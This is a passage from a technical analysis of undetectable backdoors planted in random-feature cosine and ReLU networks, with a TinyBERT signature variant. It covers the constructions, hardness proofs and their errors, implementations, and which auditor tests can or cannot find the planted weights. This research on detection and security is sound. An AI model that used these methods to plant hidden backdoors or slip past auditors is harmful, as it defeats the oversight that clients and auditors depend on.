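The published proof leaves out the factor 2π. It relies on the cosine being 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes no faster than its argument, but the argument here is 2π times the offset. The factor matters in the example, where an offset of 0.002 caused an error of 0.007. The theorem still holds after the correction, because the trainer can make the layers thinner by any constant factor.

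The distance |S(x)| is the classifier's margin at x. The 2022 paper's Assumption 6.1 requires Train-Halfspace to return weights that give a margin of at least m^(−a) on every valid input, where a is some constant. The classifier may still get inputs wrong, as long as its weighted sum is not extremely close to zero. This requirement is mild on most inputs, because with a weight vector of length 1, a weighted sum that training had not pushed in either direction would typically be around 0.7 in size. The largest possible size is √m.

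The assumption can't hold at every point of a continuous input space, however. The weighted sum changes continuously with the input, so it must be exactly zero somewhere on a path from an approved application to a refused one. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the backdoor works on any set of inputs where the assumption holds. For inputs near the boundary, they say Activate could use standard methods for finding adversarial examples, since a small change is enough to flip the decision.

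The trainer controls the size of the offsets through the noise width β of the pancakes. Each offset is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation β, so the chance that it exceeds τ is at most about exp(−τ²/(2β²)). (The published formula omits the minus sign, and without it the bound would be larger than 1.) If β is a tenth of τ, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻²² per feature, so even a very wide network will almost certainly have no offset above τ.

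Collins and colleagues found a more substantial gap where the proof compares the total error with the margin. The paper sets τ = D^(−b), where b is a constant exponent unrelated to the phases, and requires b > a + 10. Leaving out the 2π, what the argument needs is

√m · D^(−b) < m^(−a), or equivalently m^(a + ½) < D^b.

Whether this holds depends on how fast m grows with D. The published argument uses the fact that m is at least D, but a lower bound on m does not help, because a wider network has a larger total error and a smaller guaranteed margin. For example, if the trainer wants a kernel error of ε = 1/D, m grows roughly like D³. If a = 5, b must then exceed 16.5, but the paper's rule would accept 16.

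A large enough b always fixes the problem, because the theorem already assumes that D, 1/ε and log(1/δ) are polynomially related, so m is at most some fixed power of D. Collins and colleagues make this correction, but their rearranged inequality gives the exponent of m as ½ − a when it should be ½ + a.

An implementation can easily set τ too large for the backdoor to work reliably. The parameter search in Collins and colleagues' code looked for the smallest exponents that kept the offsets within τ, but did not check the margin. For a key with ten nonzero coordinates, it chose τ = 0.1. With 1,200 features, the total error could reach 2π · √1200 · 0.1 ≈ 22, far above any ordinary margin, and the backdoor did not always work. At τ = 0.001, the bound fell to 0.22 and almost every prediction flipped.

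The bound covers the worst case, in which all the errors push the sum in the same direction. If their signs are unrelated, most of the error cancels and the total is typically about 4.4β, however many features there are. The backdoor can therefore work on most inputs with much thicker layers than the proof requires, although guaranteeing that it works on every input with a sufficient margin requires the thinner layers.

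Thinner layers make the rejection sampler very slow. At τ = k⁻³ and k = 32, Collins and colleagues estimate that it needs 10 to 100 million draws to produce 1,200 vectors, while the exact sampler takes the same time as before. Thinner layers also weaken the security guarantee. The approximation factor in the theorem of Bruna and colleagues is about k/β, so reducing β tenfold makes the factor ten times larger, and the guarantee then relies on the hardness of an easier problem. The theorem permits this as long as the factor remains polynomial in k.

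### Why the finished network does not give the key away

Although the output weights depend on the planted features, the proof shows that they reveal nothing about the key by turning any detector for networks into a detector for weight vectors.

Suppose an efficient algorithm A can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. Then A can also be used to determine whether m vectors are all Gaussian or all drawn from sparse pancakes with the same key. Drawing m random phases, computing the features on the training data and fitting the output weights with Train-Halfspace turns the vectors into a complete network. The network is honest if the vectors are Gaussian and backdoored if they come from sparse pancakes, so A's answer for the network also identifies the vectors.

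You have run exactly Train-RFF if the vectors were Gaussian and exactly Backdoor-RFF if they were pancakes, without needing the key in either case. You can therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart with the same advantage A has in telling the two kinds of networks apart, and the only extra work is one training run. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the vectors apart, so A cannot exist.

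This argument doesn't depend on the details of Train-Halfspace, so it works for any efficient fitting routine and any training data. It would still work if the trainer also disclosed the data, the phases and a log of how the output weights developed, because you could produce all of these yourself from the m vectors. It would fail if the trainer had to disclose something that depends on the key other than through those vectors, such as the key itself or an altered input.

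The m vectors must share a single key, because one key has to flip all the features. The hardness assumption must therefore cover many draws with the same secret. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could learn practically nothing from a single planted vector when k is reasonably large, because its secret direction is random. The layers only become visible across many vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues' lemma compares the Gaussian and planted distributions without specifying the number of draws, so read literally, it could cover just one. But the proof needs many draws with a fixed secret direction, which is how Bruna and colleagues define the pancake problem, and their theorem covers any polynomial number of samples.

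### What k and D contribute

The lattice theorem concerns pancakes whose secret direction can have nonzero entries in every coordinate. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to sparse keys with another short reduction. It takes m vectors in k dimensions, places their entries in the same k random positions out of D, and fills the remaining positions with fresh Gaussian numbers. This turns Gaussian vectors in k dimensions into Gaussian vectors in D dimensions, and pancakes into sparse pancakes. Anyone who could detect the sparse pancakes could therefore detect the original ones in k dimensions.

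The security guarantee thus comes from a lattice problem in k dimensions, not D. The extra D − k coordinates contain only noise that anyone could add. They may make an auditor's work harder, since the auditor does not know which k coordinates matter, but this proof does not account for that difficulty. Gupte and colleagues' reduction for sparse secrets partly accounts for it, although D enters their condition only through a logarithm.

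Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper combines these results. For any constant c, the trainer can choose k = D^(1/c), so that the key changes at most D^(1/c) coordinates and has length 2D^(1/(2c)). Adding the key flips the prediction if Assumption 6.1 holds. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if either GapSVP or SIVP is hard for quantum computers, because an efficient detector would yield an algorithm for both.

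Because k is a fixed power of D, an auditor whose running time is polynomial in D also runs in time polynomial in k, the dimension of the lattice problem. If k were only about log D, such an auditor could take 2^O(k) steps, which is enough to solve GapSVP in k dimensions with known algorithms, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

The choice of k also sets the length of the key. The next table shows some combinations, along with the shorter key that the lattice theorem would allow for Gaussians of variance 1. For comparison, the last column gives √D, the approximate range of naturally occurring adversarial examples.

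| Inputs D | Nonzero coordinates k | Key length 2√k | Shortest key the theorem allows, 0.8√k | √D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 11 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 123 | 123 | 22 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 8.0 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 25 | 1,000 |

For k = 100, the key and the guarantee from the lattice reduction are the same whether the network has ten thousand inputs or a million. The key's length is just a smaller fraction of √D in the larger network. With the standard length of 2√k, the key is shorter than √D whenever k is less than D/4.

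More security requires a longer key, but the length grows slowly. Increasing k from 100 to 1,000 makes the dimension of the lattice problem ten times as large and the key only about three times as long. However, the key then changes 1,000 inputs instead of 100, which may be the more serious limitation in some applications. For example, a loan application with five fields can accommodate such a key only if the bank encodes the fields as many separate numbers and the applicant can change those numbers independently.

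At the other end of the table, a key with ten nonzero coordinates is short, but its security proof relies on lattice problems in only ten dimensions, so it offers no real assurance. Collins and colleagues used keys with 5 to 40 nonzero coordinates. They say they chose these sizes for convenience and did not check them against any hardness threshold.

A key much shorter than √D may not be useful to its holder either, since Bogdanov and colleagues report that an efficient attacker who doesn't know the key can outperform it.

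## What can an auditor who sees every weight still not find?

Suppose the bank hires an auditor, and Snoogle keeps the key but hands over everything else: the first-layer vectors gᵢ, the phases bᵢ, the output weights wᵢ, the training data and a record of every random number it drew. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, if the lattice assumption holds, an efficient auditor with all of this can do practically no better than guess whether the network has a backdoor.

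The auditor can rerun the training from the vectors, the phases and the data, and will always get the output weights that Snoogle delivered, because Snoogle ran the honest training routine. A cryptographic proof of correct training would also succeed, unless it also had to show where the random numbers came from.

The record of random numbers doesn't help either. One standard way to make a Gaussian number is to draw a uniform number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching point on the bell curve. Snoogle can do this backwards. For a planted weight of 0.602, it writes down 0.726, the uniform number that would have produced it. Anyone can convert in both directions, so a test that recognised the invented record would also recognise the planted weights. (A short seed that Snoogle had to fix in advance would be harder to fake.)

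To see what the auditor is up against, take any vector v and compute

f(v) = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(2π⟨gᵢ, v⟩).

In an honest network, f(v) is close to exp(−2π²‖v‖²), the Gaussian kernel between two inputs that differ by v. This kernel is 1 at v = 0 and nearly zero once ‖v‖ exceeds about 0.6. In a backdoored network with thin layers, f also has a dip around the key, of the form −exp(−2π²‖v − bk‖²), and similar dips and peaks at the other multiples of the key.

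At the key, f is about −1. It is −0.17 at a distance of 0.3 from the key and −3 × 10⁻⁹ at a distance of 1. With 1,200 features, chance alone moves f by about 0.02, which hides the dip at distance 1. An auditor who searches by following the slope of f can therefore find a usable slope only within a few tenths of the key, which lies 2√k away in an unknown direction. This rules out only one kind of search, but the lattice reduction extends the conclusion to every efficient method.

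### Why spectral detectors find nothing

The best-known detectors of backdoors look for traces of tampered training data. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied attackers who add mislabelled examples containing a trigger to the training set. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. As few as 250 corrupted examples could make the network misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger.

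The corrupted examples share the trigger, so the network learns to represent them similarly. The detector takes all training examples with a given label, computes the network's internal representation of each one and subtracts the average. It then finds the direction in which the representations vary most and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction. Tran and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples as suspect, which brought the misclassification rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

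Researchers still build on this method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) runs it separately on each participant's data when several participants train a model together.

The detector cannot find the random-feature backdoor in the training data, because the data are the bank's own and contain no corrupted examples. It might still flag some unusual but uncorrupted records. If the bank deleted them and retrained the output layer, the key would still work, because the planted first layer would be unchanged and the key flips its features whatever the output weights are.

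Applying the same mathematics to the first-layer vectors also fails, because the layers barely change the variance in any direction.

Tran and colleagues wrote that anyone designing an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, never creates them. In a random-feature network, backpropagation doesn't adjust the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral detectors as a sign that backdoors planted through the training data are probably detectable.

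### Checking a key is easy

An auditor who has a candidate key can test it by computing ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ modulo 1 for every feature. The results cluster at ½ for the true key and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for an unrelated vector of similar length. If the auditor counts a result within 0.1 of ½ as a match, an unrelated vector matches on about a fifth of the features, and the chance that it matches on all 1,200 is about 10⁻⁸³⁹. For a key with ten nonzero coordinates, the test takes 12,000 multiplications.

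An auditor who learns the key can therefore detect the backdoor. A customer who shows the auditor an application before and after Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" reveals the key, which is the difference between the two versions. But the test can't show that a network has no backdoor, because ruling out even a million candidate keys gives the auditor almost no information about the rest.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could try every possible hidden direction. According to *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, a number of samples proportional to the dimension is usually enough to identify the right one if computing time doesn't matter. The honest algorithm already calls for more features than that, so the network doesn't need to be especially wide.

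### How small is too small?

The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how large k must be. A rough calculation shows that trying every possible key is practical when keys are small.

With D = 64 and k = 5, there are 7.6 million ways to choose five of the 64 coordinates. On the correct five coordinates, a random vector of the right length lands within 0.25 of the key or its negative about once in 270,000 tries, which is close enough for the dip in f to stand out clearly among all the wrong guesses. The search therefore needs about two trillion guesses with 6,000 multiplications each, which would take about twenty minutes on a graphics processor that performs 10¹³ multiplications per second.

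With k = 10, the same search would take the same processor about 90 million years. Most of the increase comes from not knowing which coordinates matter, since there are 150 billion ways to choose ten out of 64. If the auditor knew which ten mattered, for instance because applicants can freely alter only ten inputs, the search would take five to six hours.

Random guessing is the crudest possible attack, so a large number here proves little. A more serious attempt would use lattice reduction, the family of algorithms to which LLL belongs. In the method of Diakonikolas and Kane, adapted to this backdoor, the auditor uses the fact that 2⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is close to an odd whole number nᵢ for every feature. The search then goes as follows:

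1. Take 2D of the vectors gᵢ. Since they have only D coordinates, they satisfy at least D independent linear relations of the form Σcᵢgᵢ = 0.
2. The unknown whole numbers nᵢ must approximately satisfy the same relations. Use LLL to look for small whole numbers that do.
3. Once the nᵢ are known, solve for the key by least squares.

With only D + 1 vectors, there is a single relation, and the proof requires layers thinner than about 2^(−D²), up to constants in the exponent. Using 2D vectors raises this limit to about 2^(−D), but for large D, layers in the backdoor's intended range are still far thicker. *Beyond Parallel Pancakes* (2021) develops a different kind of algorithm for such mixtures and also predicts that lattice-reduction methods will be brittle and work only when the layers are extremely thin.

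These statements also describe what happens as the dimension grows, so they don't settle whether a modern lattice-reduction program could find layers of width 0.001 in 64 dimensions, a small dimension by the standards of lattice cryptography.

### The first implementation

For the master's thesis *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (Radboud University, 2025), van Harskamp built four of these backdoors. Two of them add a digital-signature check to TinyBERT, a small language model that rates how similar two sentences are. One uses the standard RSA signature scheme, which anyone who reads the code can spot. The other uses the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar scheme, rewritten as neural-network operations to make it less conspicuous. This second version increased the running time from about 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, mostly because of the hash function.

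The other two are the random-feature backdoors for cosine and ReLU networks. Van Harskamp tested both on the simple task of deciding whether a point in the plane lies inside or outside a circle. The accuracies are averages over ten runs with 2,000 inputs.

| | Cosine network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 99.36% | 54.62% |
| Backdoored network | 99.31% | 52.83% |
| Backdoored network, key added to inputs | 6.62% | 45.30% |
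| Backdoored network, random noise added to inputs | 50.19% | 43.38% |

The cosine backdoor clearly works, since adding the key turns nearly every correct answer into a wrong one. The ReLU result is uninformative because the network without a backdoor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, and random noise lowers the accuracy more than the key does. Van Harskamp concludes that the white-box backdoors are of little practical use until someone finds a version for more capable models.

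Van Harskamp measured accuracy and running time but ran no detection test. The claim that the cosine backdoor is undetectable rests entirely on the theory, which gives no guarantee for a network with two inputs. An auditor could plot its first-layer vectors and see the stripes. The thesis also describes the pancake problem as "believed to be NP-hard". That doesn't follow from the reduction, because the known NP-hardness proofs for lattice problems cover much smaller approximation factors than those the reduction uses.

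The thesis's method of drawing the planted vectors would also be a problem in larger networks. It draws an ordinary Gaussian vector and moves it along the secret direction to the nearest layer. This is fast and discards no draws, but the rounding increases the variance along the secret direction to about 1 + 1/(12γ²), where γ is the length of the key.

For γ = 8 the excess is 0.0013, whereas the exact distribution differs from a Gaussian by about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. A covariance test could detect the rounded version with roughly 590,000 vectors per input dimension. Few real networks are that wide, but the excess shrinks only polynomially as the key gets longer, which invalidates a guarantee meant to hold for any polynomial number of features. A trainer who uses the exact sampler avoids the problem.

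### Testing for detection

Collins and colleagues implemented the cosine backdoor in September 2026 with ordinary Python libraries and then tried to detect it. Their main network had D = 64 inputs, a key with k = 10 nonzero coordinates and m = 1,200 features. They trained the output layer on 6,000 examples for 800 passes through the data. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

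They first checked their two samplers. Draws from the exact sampler matched the theoretical density (p = 0.54), and all their inner products with the key were within 0.1 of a half-integer. For the rejection sampler, 96% of the inner products were within this tolerance. It tests each vector's position after adding noise, so some accepted vectors are slightly outside the tolerance.

With the rejection sampler and a tolerance of 0.1, the key flipped 86.9% of predictions, compared with about half for a random key. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raised the key's rate to 99.8%, or 99.9% with the exact sampler. Collins and colleagues then used six tests to compare backdoored and clean networks. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a detection.

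| Test | Tolerance 0.1, rejection sampler | Tolerance 0.001, rejection sampler | Tolerance 0.001, exact sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights against a standard Gaussian (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.981 |
| Normality of the weights (Shapiro–Wilk) | 0.178 | 0.329 | 0.276 |
| Unusual eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | none | none | none |
| Distribution of the raw outputs | 0.081 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
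| Share of positive predictions | 0.737 | 0.514 | 0.797 |
| Distribution of the standardised margins | 0.306 | 0.454 | 0.875 |

None of the tests detected the backdoor. But none of them searches for a hidden direction, and their failure was predictable.

The eigenvalue test would have given the same result even if the lattice assumption were false. With 1,200 vectors in 64 dimensions, random variation hides any direction whose variance exceeds 1 by less than √(64/1200), or about 0.23. Half-integer pancakes produce a larger excess only if the key is shorter than about 0.5. The key in this experiment has a length of 6.3, which makes the excess less than 10⁻³³⁹.

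The two tests of individual weights measure the vectors along the 64 input axes. The layers are visible only along directions within about three degrees of the secret one, and an input axis would be that close only if a single coordinate made up almost the entire key. The other three tests compare the networks' outputs on ordinary inputs, without the key added.

Collins and colleagues knew that a test can find no difference simply because it is too weak. To rule this out, they ran the same tests on two clean networks and again found no significant difference. But this comparison measures how often the tests raise false alarms, and a test that never rejected anything would do equally well. To show that the tests can detect a planted direction, they would have needed to try them on a backdoor designed to be detectable. For example, a key of length 0.4 would raise the variance by about 0.6,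 which the eigenvalue test should detect.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't describe the data set. A score of 68.8% may or may not be much better than always giving the more common answer. Collins and colleagues compared only the overall share of positive predictions because, they report, two clean networks make unrelated decisions on the same inputs. Networks that approximate the same kernel well and learn from the same data should mostly agree, so the features probably didn't approximate the kernel well in this experiment.

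The implementation shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can plant a working backdoor without noticeably affecting accuracy. Collins and colleagues claim no cryptographic security at these sizes. They also name a harder test that they did not attempt, in which the auditor chooses each query based on the previous answers.

### Does a less sparse key make detection easier?

Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten settings, with D between 64 and 128, k between 5 and 40, and m between 600 and 2,400. The share of nonzero coordinates, k/D, ranged from 8% to 50%. They expected detection to become easier as this share grew, reasoning that "a less sparse secret is an easier statistical target".

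They found no such trend. They first set the tolerance to 1/k, which ranged from 0.2 for the smallest key to 0.025 for the largest. With these tolerances, the lowest p-value was 0.120 for the weights and 0.076 for the outputs. After they tightened the tolerance to 1/k³, the key flipped at least 99.9% of predictions in every setting, and the lowest p-value for the weights was 0.086.

The theory predicts the opposite of what they expected. In Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, security depends on the hardness of a lattice problem in k dimensions, so for a fixed number of inputs, a denser key (larger k) has a stronger guarantee. A denser key is also harder to find by exhaustive search, because it has more possible directions and, up to k = D/2, more ways to choose its coordinates.

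The weakest setting in the experiment should therefore be the sparsest one, with D = 64 and k = 5, where random guessing would find the key in about twenty minutes. In this setting, the tests gave p-values of 0.455 for the weights and 0.388 for the outputs.

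## How does the version for ReLU networks work, and at which sizes does it stay hidden?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the backdoor for ReLU networks in an appendix. Its secrecy depends on the hardness of the planted clique problem, not of lattice problems. They only sketch the proof and say they did not try to optimise the construction. With their stated parameters, simple tests can detect the planted weights, and the key is hardly more useful than an ordinary vector of the same length.

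### The honest network and the planted one

The honest algorithm, Train-Random-ReLU, draws m vectors gᵢ of D independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each feature is ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and the network approves an input when the average feature exceeds a threshold τ:

h(x) = sgn(−τ + (1/m) Σᵢ ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩)).

The threshold is the only number the trainer takes from the data, since every feature has the same output weight, 1/m. According to the paper, the argument also works for unequal weights if they are non-negative, add up to 1 and are spread over enough features. A normally trained output layer also has negative weights, so larger features don't necessarily raise the sum.

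A dishonest trainer uses the algorithm Backdoor-Random-ReLU. The trainer picks a secret vector ν of length 1 with k nonzero coordinates, then draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance I + θνν^T, where the strength θ is between 0 and 1. The variance is 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

To draw such a vector, the trainer can take an ordinary Gaussian vector and stretch its component along ν by a factor of √(1 + θ). Suppose that ν has the entries 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on its four nonzero coordinates, and that the Gaussian vector has 0.312, −1.104, 0.386 and 0.789 there. Its component along ν is 1.296. For θ = 1, stretching increases this component to 1.832 and changes the four numbers to 0.580, −1.372, 0.654 and 1.057. Vectors drawn this way form a cloud that is slightly wider along ν, without the layers that appear in the cosine network.

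To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to an input, where λ is the length of the change. This adds λ⟨gᵢ, ν⟩ to each inner product, which is positive for about half of the features and negative for the rest. The ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so spreading out the inner products raises the average feature. Subtracting λν has the same effect, because ⟨gᵢ, ν⟩ is as likely to be negative as positive. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a one-way backdoor because both changes raise the average.

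Their Claim A.4 covers inputs of length 1, a key with k = D^α nonzero coordinates for some α between 0 and ½, and any λ greater than 1/θ. Since θ is at most 1, the change is always longer than the input itself. (A sentence just before the claim says that the change has a length of at most 1, which contradicts this condition.)

### The average feature measures length

The proof uses the fact that the ReLU of a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π) on average, or about 0.4σ. With honest weights, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ has standard deviation ‖x‖, so the average feature approaches

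‖x‖/√(2π)

as the number of features grows. Goldwasser and colleagues do not spell out what this implies. A wide honest network approves an input if it is longer than about 2.5τ, and it ignores everything else about the input.

The inputs in Claim A.4 all have length 1, so the average feature is about 0.399 for every one of them. With 10,000 features, the random draws shift this average by about 0.006. A threshold on this average can separate the inputs only by these random differences, which are unrelated to the labels.

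This also bears on van Harskamp's circle experiment, in which even the honest ReLU network did little better than chance. Van Harskamp blames the model's limitations and calls it "borderline unusable". But if the circle is centred on the origin and the points outside it count as positive, the task requires measuring length. The low score therefore suggests that the circle was off-centre, the labels were reversed or the threshold was badly fitted. Random noise lowered the accuracy about as much as the key did, which is unsurprising because both make most inputs longer.

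The planted weights change this only slightly. For any input z, the variance of ⟨gᵢ, z⟩ becomes ‖z‖² + θ⟨z, ν⟩². If an input x has length 1 and is perpendicular to ν, as typical inputs nearly are in high dimensions, adding λν to it gives a standard deviation of √(1 + λ²(1 + θ)), compared with √(1 + λ²) in an honest network. The averages below are calculated from these formulas for very wide networks, with λ = 2 and θ = 0.5.

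| Input | Honest weights | Planted weights |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| x plus a vector of length 2, perpendicular to x and ν | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| x + 2ν | 0.892 | 1.056 |
| 3x | 1.197 | 1.197 |

The key raises the average by 0.657, but an unrelated vector of the same length raises it by 0.493, so only a quarter of the key's effect comes from the planted weights. The threshold must be near 0.4 for the network to approve some unit-length inputs and refuse others, and at that threshold both vectors lead to approval. The planted weights change the outcome only if the threshold is between 0.892 and 1.056, and the bank would then refuse every ordinary customer.

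An outsider can match the key with a perpendicular vector that is √(1 + θ) times as long. Its length is 2.45 instead of 2 in this example, and it is never more than 41% longer than the key. Tripling the input, which is also a change of length 2, works better than the key. The outsider also doesn't have to change many coordinates, since adding 2 to a single coordinate that is close to zero gives an average of about 0.89.

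The condition λ > 1/θ overstates the role of the planted variance because it comes from a loose step in the proof sketch. The sketch bounds the standard deviation after activation from below by λθ, although for a perpendicular input this deviation is always larger than λ, even if θ is zero. The sketch also omits the factor 1/√(2π) when it compares the bound with τ, so the stated condition is not always sufficient. For θ = 1 and λ = 1.1, the average rises to 0.74, which exceeds a threshold of 0.4 but not the threshold of 1 that the proof also allows.

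### From planted cliques to sparse PCA

The sparse PCA detection problem is to decide whether m vectors in D dimensions come from the standard Gaussian distribution or from one with covariance I + θνν^T, where ν is an unknown direction with k nonzero coordinates. By the same argument as for the cosine network, detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as solving this problem. (PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard method of finding the directions in which data vary most.)

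Researchers use the planted clique problem to argue that sparse PCA is hard. The problem starts with a random graph of N nodes, where a fair coin flip decides whether each pair is connected. A clique is a group of nodes that are all connected, and the largest one in such a graph has about 2 log₂ N nodes, or 27 for N = 10,000. In the planted version, someone picks K nodes and connects every pair among them. The problem is to tell the two kinds of graph apart.

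Known fast algorithms succeed when K is at least on the order of √N, which is 100 in this example. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when K is a smaller power of N. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) lists several families of algorithms that provably fail in this range, including statistical-query algorithms.

The planted clique conjecture gives weaker assurance than the lattice assumption. It directly assumes that a problem on random graphs is hard, whereas the lattice theorem shows that breaking random pancakes would solve problems on every lattice. Planted cliques are also easier to find by brute force. Checking every group of slightly more than 2 log₂ N vertices takes N^O(log N) steps, while the known algorithms for the relevant lattice problems take exponential time.

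Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, showed how to convert a graph into vectors:

1. Pick m of the nodes to become vectors and let other nodes become coordinates.
2. Write +1 in a vector's coordinate if the two nodes are connected and −1 if they are not.
3. Add coordinates filled with random signs until there are D of them, and shuffle the order.
4. Multiply each vector by a random sign, so that every coordinate averages zero.

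In a random graph, this produces independent coin flips with a variance of 1 in every direction. With a planted clique, the vectors from clique nodes have equal entries in all of the clique's coordinates, which raises the variance along a direction with k nonzero coordinates by about kK/N. When m is a fixed fraction of N and K is just below √N, the increase is just below the order of k/√m. An efficient test for such a small increase would therefore find cliques that, under the conjecture, are too small to find efficiently. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) had used planted cliques to reach a similar conclusion about particular tests, and the later paper extended it to all efficient tests.

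Berthet and Rigollet also give a polynomial-time test that detects increases of the order of k√(log D/m), close to the smallest that the conjecture allows such a test to detect. An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect increases as small as √(k log D/m), which is smaller by a factor of √k.

But the vectors in this reduction contain only +1 and −1, so the result applies to tests that must work for a broad class of distributions. An auditor of a ReLU network only needs a test that works for Gaussian weights, which might be easier to find. Brennan and Bresler closed this gap with a reduction that produces Gaussian vectors. They turn the graph's whole connection table into a covariance matrix and draw vectors with that covariance, instead of turning each row into a vector. This preserves more of the clique, which shows up in both the rows and the columns.

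For very sparse directions, their result holds even if the planted clique conjecture is true only for much smaller cliques. If cliques of size N^α are hard to detect for some α up to ½, no efficient test can detect increases of about k/√m when k grows more slowly than both m^(α/3) and D^α. Even for α = ½, m^(α/3) is less than 5 when m is 10,000. Their other main result covers all k below √D and √m, but for a version of the problem where k and θ can vary slightly.

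### Which planted weights can an auditor find?

Lemma A.2 in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper states that the planted weights are indistinguishable from Gaussian ones when m is proportional to D, θ is constant and k is at most √D. They cite Brennan and Bresler for this, but the cited hardness results cover θ only up to about k/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If k = D^α with α below ½, this limit shrinks towards zero as D grows, so any constant θ eventually exceeds it.

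Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state the assumption with a limit on θ that shrinks in this way. They assume that sparse PCA is hard when θ becomes vanishingly small compared with k√(log D/m). (They also describe the cosine backdoor as relying on sparse PCA, although it relies on the lattice assumption.)

When θ is constant, an auditor can look for the backdoor by computing the variance of each coordinate over all m vectors, a method called diagonal thresholding. If the nonzero entries of ν are equal in size, the coordinates they occupy have variance 1 + θ/k, and all others have variance 1. A variance estimated from m Gaussian numbers has a standard error of about √(2/m). The papers contain no worked example, but this formula is enough to construct one.

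If D = m = 10,000 and θ = 1, the standard error is 0.014. With k = 10, the planted coordinates have variance 1.1, about seven standard errors above 1. The highest of 10,000 honest coordinates would typically be about four standard errors above 1, so an auditor who flags every coordinate more than five standard errors above 1 would find nearly all of the planted ones and rarely flag an honest one. The direction of greatest variance within the flagged coordinates is then a good estimate of the key.

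With k = 100, the planted coordinates have variance 1.01, only 0.7 standard errors above 1, so this test does not detect them. This key size is at the upper limit of √D. Claim A.4 requires α to be strictly below ½, and for every such α the test eventually succeeds as the network grows if θ is held constant.

The auditor can also look for an unusually large eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, a test that doesn't depend on k. Without a planted direction, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(D/m))². A planted direction stands out only if θ exceeds √(D/m), a threshold known in random-matrix theory as the BBP transition. Above that threshold, it produces an eigenvalue of about (1 + θ)(1 + D/(mθ)). With D = m and θ = 1, the direction is exactly at the threshold and remains hidden from this test.

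The next table covers θ = 1 in wider networks with D = 10,000 inputs. Its last column is for a third test, which adds up the squares of all the weights.

| Features m | Nonzero coordinates k | Planted coordinates, standard errors above 1 | Largest eigenvalue, planted and honest | Total of squared weights, standard errors above honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.1 | 4.00 and 4.00 | 0.7 |
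| 10,000 | 100 | 0.7 | 4.00 and 4.00 | 0.7 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 2.50 and 2.25 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 7.1 | 2.02 and 1.21 | 7.1 |

With four times as many features, the eigenvalue test finds the key with 100 nonzero coordinates, and with a million features all three tests find it. A client could therefore make a backdoor with a fixed θ detectable by ordering a wider network. This doesn't work against the cosine backdoor, because the lattice theorem covers any polynomial number of vectors. At the size of Collins and colleagues' cosine network, with 64 inputs and 1,200 features, a ReLU backdoor with θ = 1 would produce an eigenvalue of 2.1, compared with about 1.5 by chance. The same test found nothing in the cosine network.

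### Why no choice of θ makes the advantage negligible

A more basic problem is that an auditor can detect the backdoor better than chance by adding up the squared weights. With D = m = 10,000, the total for an honest network averages 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. Planting θ = 1 raises the average by 10,000, whatever k is. Flagging every network with a total above 100,005,000 catches about 64% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 36% of honest ones.

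That is weak evidence about any single network, but it gives the auditor an advantage of 0.28, and undetectability requires a negligible advantage. The advantage stays the same as the network grows, as long as m = D. Lemma A.2 therefore fails for constant θ even when k = √D, where the other two tests detect nothing.

The planted total exceeds the honest one by θ√(m/(2D)) standard errors, so reducing θ makes the advantage smaller. But if θ shrinks like a fixed power of 1/D, the advantage does too, which is too slow to count as negligible.

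The planted clique problem has the same weakness. A clique of K nodes adds about K²/4 connections to a random graph of N nodes, and the total number of connections has a standard deviation of about 0.35N. For N = 10,000 and K = 50, the clique adds about 600 connections, against a standard deviation of 3,500. Counting connections therefore gives an advantage of about 0.07, even though the clique is smaller than √N. Accordingly, the formal conjecture in Brennan and Bresler's paper is only that the advantage of any efficient algorithm tends to zero, at no specified rate.

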